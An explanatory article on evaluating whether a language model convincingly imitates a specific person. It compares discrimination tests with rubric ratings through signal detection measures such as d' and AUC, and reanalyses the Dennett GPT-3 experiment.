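# Discrimination tests and rubric ratings for judging whether a model captures a person

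## What does it mean for a model to capture a person, and how can judges be asked about it?

A large language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. With some preparation, it can answer in the manner of a particular person, such as a philosopher, a novelist, a colleague or a dead relative. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant that replies to email as its owner would, and a chat program that grandchildren could consult after a grandparent's death. The paper distinguishes "personal" agents, which replicate someone, from "personalized" agents, which are tools that adapt to a user's preferences. A personalized agent succeeds if its user finds it useful, but a personal agent succeeds only if it is like the person it replicates, which somebody has to judge.

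There are two main ways to ask judges whether a model captures a person. In a discrimination test, judges try to tell the person's own answers from the model's. In a rubric rating, they score answers on a written scale. The target person is the real individual the model is meant to imitate. A judge can be an expert on the target person, an acquaintance, a stranger, or another language model (an LLM judge).

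Models also play demographic types, such as a rural pensioner, and fictional characters. *AI YOU Town* (2026) points out that the traits of types and characters are defined from outside and stay largely fixed, while a real person adapts and changes preferences over the years. A real person can also answer the same question as the model, which gives judges an answer to compare with the imitation.

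### How developers make a model imitate someone

The simplest method is a prompt, which is text the model receives before it replies. The prompt can include a description of the target person, some facts, or samples of their writing. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) gave its prompted models a chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages. Wellyanto and colleagues used their lead author as the target person and wrote a much fuller prompt. It contained adjectives based on his results from a 120-item personality questionnaire, notes on his writing habits, and a 2,400-word autobiography.

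A person may have left ten years of messages, too many to fit in a prompt. In retrieval, a search program compares the current conversation with an archive of the person's writings and adds the most similar passages to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues cut an archive of 434,085 messages into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and retrieved the 50 closest chunks each time. Old messages made up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens. Similar passages are not always useful, however. Shi and colleagues noticed that ordinary retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated memories, so they had a model condense the messages first into single experiences and then into broader themes, and searched from the themes down.

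Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The developers take real conversations, give the model everything up to the point where the target person replied, and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, to make the actual reply more probable. Shi and colleagues used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA in *Individual Turing Test*, and combined it with retrieval. They report that fine-tuning mostly shapes style, while retrieved messages keep opinions in line with the person's past. This is plausible because every one of several thousand short replies shows the person's brevity, slang and punctuation, but perhaps only two or three express a given opinion. Fine-tuning can therefore capture a person's manner fairly easily and still miss much of the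 rest.

### What there is to capture

Ruth Ansell, an invented target person, is a retired bridge engineer who writes a short weekly column for her local newspaper. Her wording and tone are easy to describe, since she writes clipped sentences and dry jokes. The facts about her life include the thirty years she spent working on railway bridges. Her opinions include that the town council wastes money and that old bridges are beautiful. When she reasons, she wants a measurement before she commits herself. She also has characteristic reactions, such as promptly mailing a page of load calculations to a reader who calls her heartless.

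*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test questions for such models, divides likeness along similar lines. Three of its components concern what a person says (opinions, memory, reasoning) and three concern how the person says it (vocabulary, tone, sentence structure). Its example of reasoning is a social media user who argues from visible details across different topics. In one reply, the user infers from a roof without snow that the house below must be very warm. In another, the user points to a narrow river channel with a road beside it and doubts that drifting on the ice explains a fall into the water.

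Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that a reply can mention correct facts about a person and still be out of character. For example, a model of Ruth might repeatedly bring up the railway bridges but also urge consideration for everyone's feelings, which would be out of character for her.

Reactions to new or hostile questions should be judged separately. Du and colleagues count an opinion as consistent only if the reply repeats a view the person has already stated, so their definition excludes new opinions on new topics. Yet new topics are where an imitation has the least material to copy. What a character says about itself may also be a poor guide to what it does. In *ANIMASK* (2026), models played fictional characters in simulated stories, and a character's interview score did not predict how much its assigned persona changed its choices.

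### Shallow imitations, caricatures, tells and near misses

Suppose a reader asks Ruth whether the council should close an old footbridge because it cannot guarantee that the bridge is safe. Here are her answer and two imitations, all invented.

- Ruth: "Close it. I walked across on Sunday and enjoyed every step, and that is not an inspection."
- An imitation: "Leave it be. Ninety years it has stood, and it will outlast the committee."
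- Another imitation: "On balance I would support closing the bridge until engineers have inspected it, because public safety should come first."

"Leave it be" is a shallow imitation, one that reproduces a person's wording and tone but not their views, reasoning or reactions. It has Ruth's clipped sentences and her dig at the committee, but its conclusion is not hers and rests on the kind of sentiment she would not accept as evidence. "On balance" gives her view and her reason, but in a generic voice.

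A caricature exaggerates the traits a person is known for. A caricature of Ruth might read, "Close the bridge, then close the council, and weigh both for scrap." In *CoMPosT*, a study of how models simulate demographic groups, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) require a caricature both to exaggerate and to individuate, meaning that the exaggerated features must set the subject apart from other people. A complete distortion is therefore not a caricature. Caricatures are awkward to judge because readers may recognise Ruth in one faster than in her own column.

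A tell is a superficial cue that reveals an imitation but has no bearing on whether it captures the person. In "Close it. I hope this helps!", the second sentence is a chat assistant's habit, and a developer could delete it without bringing the model any closer to Ruth's way of thinking. Timing can also be a tell. Shi and colleagues timed their models' messages to match each target person's typing speed, so that judges could not identify a model just by its quick replies.

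A near miss is a plausible answer that fits the situation but not the target person. For example, a sensible neighbour might say, "Keep it open at weekends with a steward at each end, because people would miss the walk." Researchers use near misses to test judges, since a judge who scores this answer as highly as Ruth's own is responding to general good sense rather than to Ruth. Li and colleagues make some of theirs by pairing a profile that describes one personality trait with a reply that a model wrote for a different trait in the same scenario. Du and colleagues rely partly on other real people's replies to similar posts.

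### The formats a judge may face

In a yes/no test, a friend of Ruth's sees one answer, or talks to one conversation partner, and judges whether it is real. The verdict depends partly on how different real and imitated answers seem to the friend (sensitivity) and partly on how much evidence the friend demands before calling an answer real (the criterion). *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010), which discusses people tasting nearly identical foods, describes the criterion as where the judge "draws the line". A trusting friend may accept "Leave it be" while a suspicious one rejects it, even if both are equally good at telling Ruth's answers from imitations.

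Some researchers let the judge answer in degrees. In a study by Shi and colleagues, participants rated their conversation partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"). This is a yes/no test with finer steps, not a rubric, because participants reported how sure they were that the partner was human rather than how well the replies suited the person.

In a forced choice, the friend sees the real answer together with one or more imitations and must pick the real one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that the judge needs no criterion, or private threshold, because they compare the options with each other and pick the one that seems most genuine. This assumes that the judge has no prior leaning towards, say, the first option. Guessing succeeds half the time with two options and a third of the time with three, so the same percentage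 of correct picks means different things in the two cases. The options can also be live chat partners, as in Wellyanto and colleagues' game, where an interrogator chats with the target person and an impersonator together, then names the real one.

Du and colleagues set a four-option question in which the model under test has to find the person's own reply. Although it is multiple choice, it differs from this kind of forced choice because it measures whether the model can recognise the person, which is a different skill from writing something that would pass for the person's work.

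In a ranking, the friend puts all the answers in order of plausibility. Guo and colleagues used this format, shuffling the real reply with replies from five versions of their model. The friend's top pick works like a forced choice, and the rest of the order shows which imitations were more convincing.

In a rubric rating, the friend scores each answer on a written scale, overall or for several named qualities, without having to pick the real one. Developers often give this job to LLM judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common set-ups for them: scoring one response by itself, choosing the better of two, and scoring a response with a reference answer. Choosing the better of two is a discrimination test only if one of the two is real and the judge has to find it.

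The table shows what a trusting friend might record in each format for the three answers about the footbridge.

| Format | The friend's record | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, one answer at a time | "Close it": real. "Leave it be": real. "On balance": not real. | How convincing each answer was, and whether "Leave it be" passed on merit or through the friend's trusting nature |
| Forced choice among three | "Close it" | Which imitation came closer, and whether the choice was easy or a guess |
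| Ranking | "Close it", then "Leave it be", then "On balance" | The distances between the places, and the reasons for the order |
| Rubric, wording and opinion from 1 to 5 | "Close it": 4 and 5. "Leave it be": 5 and 2. "On balance": 2 and 5. | Which answer the friend believes is real, and any quality that the scale does not name |

Ruth's own answer gets only a 4 for wording because its second sentence is longer than her usual ones. Real people do not always sound like themselves. Averaging the two scores causes a more serious problem. "Leave it be" and "On balance" both average 3.5, although the first has Ruth's voice and the second has her judgement, so the average hides which one is the shallow imitation.

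The wording of the scale also affects how replies rank. Du and colleagues use a single score from 1 to 5, on which a reply that contradicts the person's opinion gets a 1 whatever its style, and one that keeps the opinion but flattens the tone gets a 3. On this scale, "Leave it be" gets a 1 and "On balance" gets a 3, although the friend ranked "Leave it be" higher.

### Two different questions

Food scientists make a similar distinction. The 2021 review *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* separates difference tests, in which tasters report whether they can tell two products apart, from descriptive tests, in which they say how the products differ.

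A discrimination test checks whether judges can find any difference between the real answers and the imitated ones. If the friend picks out Ruth's answer because both imitations end with "I hope this helps!", the friend scores as well as someone who noticed that the imitations lack her respect for inspections. If judges can't pick out her answer, that shows only that these judges found no difference they could use on these questions. A stranger who has never read Ruth's column may have little to go on except whether an answer sounds human.

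In a rubric rating, the judge decides how well an answer fits the judge's own idea of the person, and that idea may be wrong. A judge who knows Ruth only as a fierce critic of the council could give a caricature of her top marks and mark down her real answer for agreeing with the council. This mistake would show up only if the judge also scored Ruth's real answers without being told which answers were real.

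The formats also differ in whether they need the person's real answers. A discrimination test always does, but a rating can do without them. Real answers are hard to get from a busy philosopher, and for a dead one they are limited to what is already written down. Li and colleagues score replies against a personality profile alone, whereas Du and colleagues give their LLM judge the person's actual reply as the standard. A judge with the actual reply has less need for a general idea of the person, but it will mark down an answer that Ruth might well have given on another day because it differs from the one she gave.

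## How can the two kinds of judgement be put on one scale?

Suppose one of Ruth's friends picks out her real answer in 70% of the pairs he sees, and another rates the model's answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. Both have judged the same imitation, but we can't tell from these two numbers whether they agree.

Signal detection theory gives such results a common unit. *Detection Theory*, a widely used guide by Macmillan, Creelman and Hautus, presents it as a way of turning reports of subjective experience into quantitative data. The theory assumes that every answer gives the judge some evidence that it is real, a feeling of "that's Ruth" that is stronger for some answers than for others. Ruth's own answers produce more of this feeling on average than the model's, but the two sets overlap, because Ruth sometimes writes a flat sentence and the model sometimes happens to sound like her. Sensitivity,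 written d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the judge's evidence. Nobody can observe that evidence directly, so researchers infer the distance from the judge's right and wrong judgements.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

In a yes/no test, a researcher mixes 100 of Ruth's answers with 100 imitations and shows them to a friend one at a time. Calling one of Ruth's answers real is a hit, and calling an imitation real is a false alarm. The researcher needs only the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, since the other two outcomes make up the rest of each hundred.

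The calculation uses a function, z, that converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A proportion of 0.50 lies in the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. A proportion of 0.84 lies about one standard deviation above the middle, and 0.16 lies about one below. The two measures are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

To see why this works, suppose the evidence from imitations averages 0, the evidence from real answers averages d', and both have a standard deviation of 1. The friend says "real" when the evidence exceeds a threshold k. The share of imitations above k gives z(F) = −k, and the share of real answers above k gives z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves d'. The criterion c is the threshold minus the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative for a friend who says "real" too readily and positive for one who is too reluctant.

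Here are three invented friends who perceive the same difference between Ruth and the model.

| Friend | Real answers called real | Imitations called real | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 93% | 69% | 62% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Even-handed | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 31% | 7% | 62% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A developer who tested the model on the trusting friend could report that it passed as Ruth 69% of the time, but with the suspicious friend the figure would be 7%. Accuracy is not much more reliable, because it depends on the mix of answers as well as on the threshold. If the researcher had shown 90 real answers for every 10 imitations, the trusting friend would have scored 87% and the even-handed friend still 69%, even though neither friend's ability to recognise Ruth would have changed.

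Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, criticize memory researchers for sometimes comparing people on hit rates alone, which cannot separate a good memory from a habit of saying yes. Reporting only how often a model fools people is the same mistake with false alarms instead of hits, because a high rate could come from a convincing model or from judges who tend to call any response real.

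d' can't be calculated directly when a friend makes no errors of one kind. If the friend calls all 20 real answers real, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people trying to spot AI teammates, applies this correction to every rate. With 20 hits out of 20 and 4 false alarms out of 20, the corrected rates are 20.5/21 and 4.5/21, and d' is about 2.8. This figure depends heavily on the correction, so it shows little more than that d' is high.

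### Picking the real answer from two or more

In a two-way forced choice, the friend is right whenever the evidence from Ruth's answer exceeds the evidence from the imitation. On average the gap between them is d'. The variances of two independent quantities add up, so the gap has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the gap is above zero is therefore:

proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)

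Here Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Rearranging gives d' = √2 × z(proportion correct). A friend with a d' of 1 picks correctly 76% of the time. In a yes/no test with equal numbers of real and imitated answers, the same friend could reach only 69%, even with the best threshold, so changing the format alone can raise the score from 69% to 76%.

With more than two options, Ruth's answer has to beat every imitation at once. For m options:

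proportion correct = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m−1) dx, over all values of x

In this integral, x is the evidence from Ruth's answer, and φ(x − d') is the height of the normal curve there, which reflects how often her answers produce that much evidence. Φ(x) is the chance that one imitation falls below x, and raising it to the power m − 1 gives the chance that all of them do. The integral has no simple solution, so people use tables or software. The d' values here come from *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979), which recalculated an older table that was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of Being Correct with 1 of M Orthogonal Signals*, later found almost exactly the same values.

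| Correct picks | d' with two options | d' with three options | d' with five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.36 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 1.24 | 1.66 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.05 |

A friend who gets 50% in a two-way test has done no better than guessing. In a five-way test, guessing gets only 20%, and 50% correct implies a d' of 1.02, which would produce about 76% correct with two options. Someone guessing on 20 questions has a 59% chance of getting at least 10 right with two options, but only about a 0.3% chance with five.

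These conversions underestimate d' when a judge favors one position. Suppose a friend with a d' of 1 leans towards whichever answer comes first. The friend picks Ruth's answer 92% of the time when it is first, but only 50% of the time when it is second. Overall accuracy falls from 76% to 71%, and the formula above would give a d' of 0.78. The researcher can recover the true value by treating "first" as "yes". H is then the share of "first" responses when Ruth's answer is first, F is the share when it is second, and d' = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2. *On a signal detection approach to m-alternative forced choice with bias* (2014) extends the model to judges with this kind of bias and any number of options.

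The division by √2 is easy to overlook. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT models to compare two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by a GPT model. They computed z(H) − z(F) on "first" responses without dividing by √2, which makes every value √2 times as large as the d' of a yes/no test. When people had to find the human answer, their published sensitivity was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5, or 0.78 and 0.19 in the unit used here. The comparison between the two models is unaffected, but the published values can't be compared directly with a d' from a yes/no study.

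### Turning rubric scores into the same unit

A friend now scores 20 of Ruth's answers and 20 imitations from 1 to 5 for how well they fit her, without knowing which are which. The scores in this table are invented.

| Score | Ruth's answers | Imitations | Ruth's answers with this score or higher | Imitations with this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 65% | 25% |
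| 3 | 4 | 5 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns turn the ratings into a set of yes/no tests. If the friend had called only the 5s real, the hit rate would have been 30% and the false-alarm rate 5%. Counting the 4s as well raises these to 65% and 25%, and each lower threshold gives another pair of rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve follows the diagonal if the judge's scores do not separate the two sets, and bows towards the top left corner if the scores separate them well.

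The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real answer outscores a randomly chosen imitation, with ties counted as half. Comparing all 20 × 20 = 400 pairs gives the AUC without drawing the curve. Each of Ruth's six 5s beats 19 imitations and ties with one, earning 19.5 points (117 in all). Her seven 4s earn 17 points each (119), her four 3s earn 12.5 each (50), her two 2s earn 7 each (14), and her single 1 earns 2 from its ties. The total is 302 out of 400, so the AUC is 0.755.

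Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain why this number connects the two kinds of judgement. Computing the AUC amounts to pairing up real and imitated answers after the fact and letting the separate scores decide each pair. They credit Green and Swets, the authors of the classic 1966 book on signal detection, with the proof that the area equals the proportion correct in a two-way forced choice, whatever the shape of the two distributions. The formula for two-way choice therefore applies again:

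d_a = √2 × z(AUC)

For this friend, d_a is 0.98. d_a is a version of d' that allows the two sets of evidence to have different spreads. It is the distance between their averages divided by the square root of the mean of their variances, and it equals d' when the spreads are the same. The friend with the rubric is about as sensitive as the three friends in the yes/no test, and should pick correctly about 76% of the time from pairs and about 49% of the time from sets of five.

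A five-point scale loses some information because answers that seem slightly different to the friend get the same score. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated brain scans from 109 patients. Counting pairs gives an AUC of 0.893, while fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gives 0.911. Some rubric data has so many ties that the problem is larger than this. A researcher with access to an LLM judge's probabilities can avoid most ties. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were by a human or an AI. He used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers as the score, averaged it over both orders of the answer options, and then computed d' from the AUC.

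All of this requires scores for Ruth's own answers, because sensitivity can't be calculated from the model's mean rubric score alone. Suppose the model gets a 4 for every answer. If Ruth's answers also all get 4s, the AUC is 0.5 and the scores do not distinguish her from the model. If her answers all get 5s, the AUC is 1 and the scores distinguish them perfectly. The researcher must also hide which answers are Ruth's, because a friend who knows will probably rate them as more like her.

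The average also depends on who is scoring. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model in which the log odds of a summary getting one score rather than the score below it are:

θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion being rated, and τ is the difficulty of that step on the scale. A 3.8 could come from a strict judge rating a good imitation or a lenient judge rating a poor one. Severity has little effect on the AUC when the same judge scores both sets, because a strict judge lowers Ruth's scores along with the model's.

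AUC also leaves out the judge's criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two judges with the same AUC can have very different criteria. In pilot work, Laubrock showed four commercial models chat messages written by students and by AI models. No model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt. On those verdicts alone, all four look very poor at the task. But the confidence ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 gave AUCs from 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, or a d_a of roughly 0.7 to 1.8. The model's ratings separated the two kinds of message fairly well, but its threshold for answering "AI" was far too high.

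A rubric AUC covers only the qualities on the scale, so researchers can compute a separate AUC for each quality. If an imitation had Ruth's voice but not her views, one would expect an AUC near 0.5 for wording and 0.9 for opinions.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula for a yes/no test assumes that the evidence varies as much across real answers as across imitated ones. This assumption could easily fail if Ruth writes some answers that nobody else could have written and others that anyone might have, while the model's imitations vary less in how distinctive they are.

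Brady and colleagues show how this can mislead with an invented memory test of 1,000 old and 1,000 new objects. Tim recognises 900 old objects and wrongly accepts 500 new ones, while John recognises 800 and wrongly accepts 150. Their d' values are 1.28 and 1.88, so John seems to have the better memory. Tim then becomes more cautious, recognising 850 old objects and wrongly accepting 100 new ones. He now beats John on both counts, and his d' rises to 2.32 although his memory hasn't changed. Brady and colleagues therefore recommend two-way forced choice by default, or ratings with a full ROC curve when researchers have to show one item at a time.

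Ratings also let us check the assumption of equal spreads. Stanislaw and Todorov describe plotting z(H) against z(F) for each threshold and fitting a straight line. Its slope equals the standard deviation of the evidence from imitations divided by that from real answers, so equal spreads give a slope of 1. For the friend's rubric scores above, the slope is about 0.88. With only 20 answers of each kind, a slope this close to 1 is no reason to doubt the assumption.

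The integral for choices among more than two options also requires the distributions for the wrong options to be "identical and independent", in Hacker and Ratcliff's words. Four imitations from the same model may be neither. In the extreme case, they are near copies that all seem equally plausible, so the friend is in effect choosing between Ruth's answer and one imitation. A friend with a d' of 1 would then pick correctly 76% of the time from five options, and a researcher using the five-option column would report a d' of almost 1.9. Mixing good and bad versions of a model also breaks the condition, because the friend can easily rule out the bad ones and choose among the rest.

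Even within a single pair, the two answers may not be independent, since both respond to the same question. A dull question can make both Ruth's answer and the model's sound unlike her. If the evidence from the two answers has a correlation of r, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)) instead of √2. For a d' of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the proportion correct rises from 76% to 84%. Pairs on the same question can therefore give a higher d' than the same answers judged separately. This is a real advantage of comparison, but the standard conversion treats it as greater sensitivity in the judge.

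Pooling judges' responses causes problems in every format. In the yes/no test, the trusting and the suspicious friend each have a d' of 0.98. If a researcher adds up their responses before calculating, the hit rate is 62%, the false-alarm rate is 38%, and d' is only 0.61. The same happens with rubric scores. Suppose a lenient judge gives Ruth 5s and the model 4s, while a strict judge gives Ruth 3s and the model 2s. Each judge has an AUC of 1, but the pooled scores have an AUC of 0.75, because the strict judge's scores for Ruth are lower than the lenient judge's scores for the model. It is safer to calculate the measure for each judge and then average. This also shows whether a few judges did well despite a weak overall result, which the study of AI teammates checked by computing d' for each participant.

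Judges who agree with each other more often can be less accurate. If errors are independent, two people like the trusting friend agree on 72% of answers and two like the even-handed friend agree on 57%, although the even-handed pair is more accurate. *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2008) applies a signal detection model to people who score written exam answers, and relates the model's parameters separately to agreement and to correct classification.

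Questions differ as well. Suppose the friend can tell the model from Ruth on half the questions, with a d' of 3, but can't distinguish them at all on the other half. In a two-way test the friend would be right 74% of the time, which converts to a d' of 0.92. In a five-way test the friend would be right about 57% of the time, which converts to 1.24. The two formats give different figures for the same friend and the same answers, and neither figure describes any actual question. With enough judgements, researchers can give each question its own place on the scale. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (2019) does this for face perception tasks, using the strategy of item response theory, the method behind many educational tests, while keeping the signal detection account of how people choose.

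### Judges who are reliably wrong

A d' below zero means the imitations seemed more real to the judge than the real answers. Stanislaw and Todorov mention two innocent causes: chance in a small sample and judges mixing up the response buttons. When d' is far below zero in a large sample, the judge must be detecting a difference but mistaking which answers are real.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of −1.11 when asked to find the human answer, or −0.78 after dividing by √2. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the human answer or the AI one. GPT-4's own answers were longer than the human ones, so this tendency helped it find the AI answer but misled it when it looked for the human one. Laubrock adds that response bias cannot explain such a result, because a reluctance to say "AI" moves the threshold for all texts alike and cannot make human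 texts seem more like AI than AI texts do. The smallest of his four commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini, gave confidence ratings with AUCs between 0.20 and 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected of a judge with no information.

For a model of a person, a strongly negative d' is no better than zero. A model whose answers are indistinguishable from Ruth's should produce a value near zero. If friends consistently prefer the model's answers to hers, the answers differ in some way that the friends mistake for Ruth. One obvious possibility is that the model caricatures her.

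### Why d' is not Cohen's d

Many psychology papers report Cohen's d, which is a different measure from d' despite the similar name. Both divide a difference between two averages by a standard deviation, but for Cohen's d researchers often use the standard deviation across participants. Cohen's d then describes how consistently a group shows an effect, while d' describes how far apart the answers seem to a judge.

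Suppose a large group of equally able judges each make 100 two-way choices and average 55% correct. Their d' is √2 × z(0.55), or 0.18, so they can barely tell Ruth from the model. Their individual scores vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The group's average is 5 points above chance, so Cohen's d is 1.0, which is conventionally a large effect. If each judge made 400 choices instead, the standard deviation would halve and Cohen's d would double to 2.0, but d' would still be 0.18.

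Whether Cohen's d is comparable to d_a depends on whether the standard deviation is taken over answers or over people. In the rubric example, Ruth's answers average 3.75 and the imitations 2.60. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of one friend's scores across answers gives 0.98, the same as d_a. A paper that reports a large Cohen's d across participants may have very good evidence that judges can detect an imitation, even if they detect it only slightly more often than chance.

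## Could experts tell Daniel Dennett's answers from a model's?

Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, was an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness, free will and the minds of machines. In March 2022 researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, on his writings, then put ten questions to both Dennett and the model. In the study, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), the same people picked out Dennett's answers and rated every answer for likeness to him, which allows a direct comparison of the two methods. GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

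The team had already tried the idea on Immanuel Kant and on Eric Schwitzgebel's own philosophy blog, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. Unlike Kant, Dennett was alive, so he could answer the same questions as the model and say what he thought of its answers. He gave his permission, and the researchers agreed not to publish any of the model's text without his consent.

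### How the test worked

The training corpus contained 15 books and 269 articles, most of what Dennett had published. The ten questions covered topics such as God, free will, animal pain, the self and whether a robot could have beliefs. Dennett wrote a short, sincere answer to each. The researchers then gave the model each question as an interview that ended with Dennett's name, as the cue for a reply.

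GPT-3 would often have written longer answers than Dennett, and readers would have been able to identify them by length. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022), the researchers prevented this by cutting the model's text at the first full stop after it reached X − 5 words, where X was the number of words in Dennett's answer. They discarded replies that were too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", about a third of the total. They also standardised the quotation marks and dashes. Then they kept the first four remaining replies to each question, regardless of quality.

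Three groups took the test:

- 25 experts on Dennett's work, whom Dennett or Strasser had nominated and contacted
- 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's blog, of whom 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett
- 98 ordinary participants with college degrees, recruited through the research platform Prolific

For each question, the experts and blog readers saw five answers in random order and guessed which was Dennett's. They then rated each answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say"). The ordinary participants did this for only five questions. Since few of them would know Dennett, the researchers told them that one answer came from a well-known philosopher and offered a $1 bonus for at least three correct guesses.

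Schwitzgebel stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. He had no doubt that the experts would have identified the model if they could have questioned it at length. They saw only one short paragraph at a time, so GPT-3 had few chances to contradict itself or become incoherent.

### What the judges chose and how they rated

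The experts got 51% right, although the researchers had predicted at least 80%. None of the 25 identified all ten of Dennett's answers, one identified nine, and most identified between three and eight.

| | Experts | Blog readers | Ordinary participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correct | 5.08 of 10 (51%) | 4.81 of 10 (48%) | 1.20 of 5 (24%) |
| Average rating of Dennett | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.11 |
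| Average rating of the model | 2.34 | 2.65 | 3.08 |
| Effect size for choosing | 1.43 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| Effect size for rating | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, so the experts and the blog readers did far better than chance. The ordinary participants scored slightly above 20%, but the difference was small enough that it could be luck.

The people who knew least about Dennett gave the model its highest average rating, 3.08. They rated Dennett's own answers almost the same, so the 3.08 reflects how they used the scale rather than what they noticed about the answers. Reported alone, it could be mistaken for a sign that the model was "somewhat like" Dennett. Judges who knew more about Dennett rated his answers higher and the model's lower.

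### The results in standard units

Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not report d', so the values below are new calculations from their published averages, using the formula for a choice among several options. The last column shows how often a judge with that d' would pick Dennett's answer over a single imitation.

| | Correct of five options | d' | Equivalent with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, as predicted | 80% | 2.05 | 93% |
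| Experts | 51% | 1.05 | 77% |
| Blog readers | 48% | 0.96 | 75% |
| Ordinary participants | 24% | 0.16 | 55% |

The experts were therefore about half as sensitive as the researchers had expected. The estimate is rough because there were only 25 experts, but the 95% confidence interval for their d', about 0.8 to 1.3, is still well below the predicted value.

Ideally, choosing and rating would be compared by calculating an AUC from each expert's ratings, but that requires ratings of individual answers, not just group averages. The next best option is to use the published effect sizes. These are versions of Cohen's d, not d', but they show how clearly the same people separated Dennett from the model in each format. The effect sizes are similar across formats, at 1.34 for choosing and 1.32 for rating among blog readers, and close to zero for both among ordinary participants.

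The experts' Cohen's d is somewhat larger for rating (1.69) than for choosing (1.43), but rating isn't necessarily the more sensitive format. Each expert made ten choices but gave fifty ratings, and more judgements per person raise Cohen's d even if the expert perceives nothing extra.

The experts chose hardly any better than the blog readers, and the gap of 0.27 questions could easily be luck. But the experts rated Dennett's answers 1.39 points above the model's, compared with 0.95 for the blog readers, and judging by the spreads that the effect sizes imply, this difference is probably real. Perhaps the experts recognised more of the imitations as poor, including in questions where one good imitation fooled them. Their choices wouldn't show this, because a choice records only the top answer. But the experts may also just have been more willing to use the ends of the scale, and the averages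 don't show which explanation is right.

The agreement between the two formats is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts always rated the answers after choosing one. An expert who had just picked an answer as Dennett's was unlikely to give it a low rating such as 2, so the ratings must partly repeat the choices, right or wrong. The experts also rated all five answers side by side, knowing that exactly one was real, which is very different from rating a single answer in isolation. To find out whether the formats really agree, the researchers would have needed a separate group of experts who only rated the answers.

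### Nine answers that fooled nobody

Nine of the model's 40 answers were not chosen by any expert. If all the imitations had been equally tempting and all the questions equally hard, only one or two would probably have gone unchosen. So the quality was uneven, which matches Dennett's impression. He told Vice that most of the model's answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong, and that he would sign on to a few of the best.

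*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that the experts gave the nine failures an average rating of 1.68, so the same answers did badly in both formats. Leaving these nine out raises the model's average only from 2.34 to about 2.53, still far below Dennett's 3.73, so they don't explain most of the gap.

The duds complicate the d' of 1.05, because the formula assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. As a rough correction, suppose each question had one dud, which in effect left the experts choosing among four answers. Their 51% correct then gives a d' of just under 0.9. In a two-way test, they would pick Dennett's answer over one of the better imitations about 73% of the time, and over an imitation drawn at random, duds included, about 80% of the time. The 77% in the table lies between these two figures.

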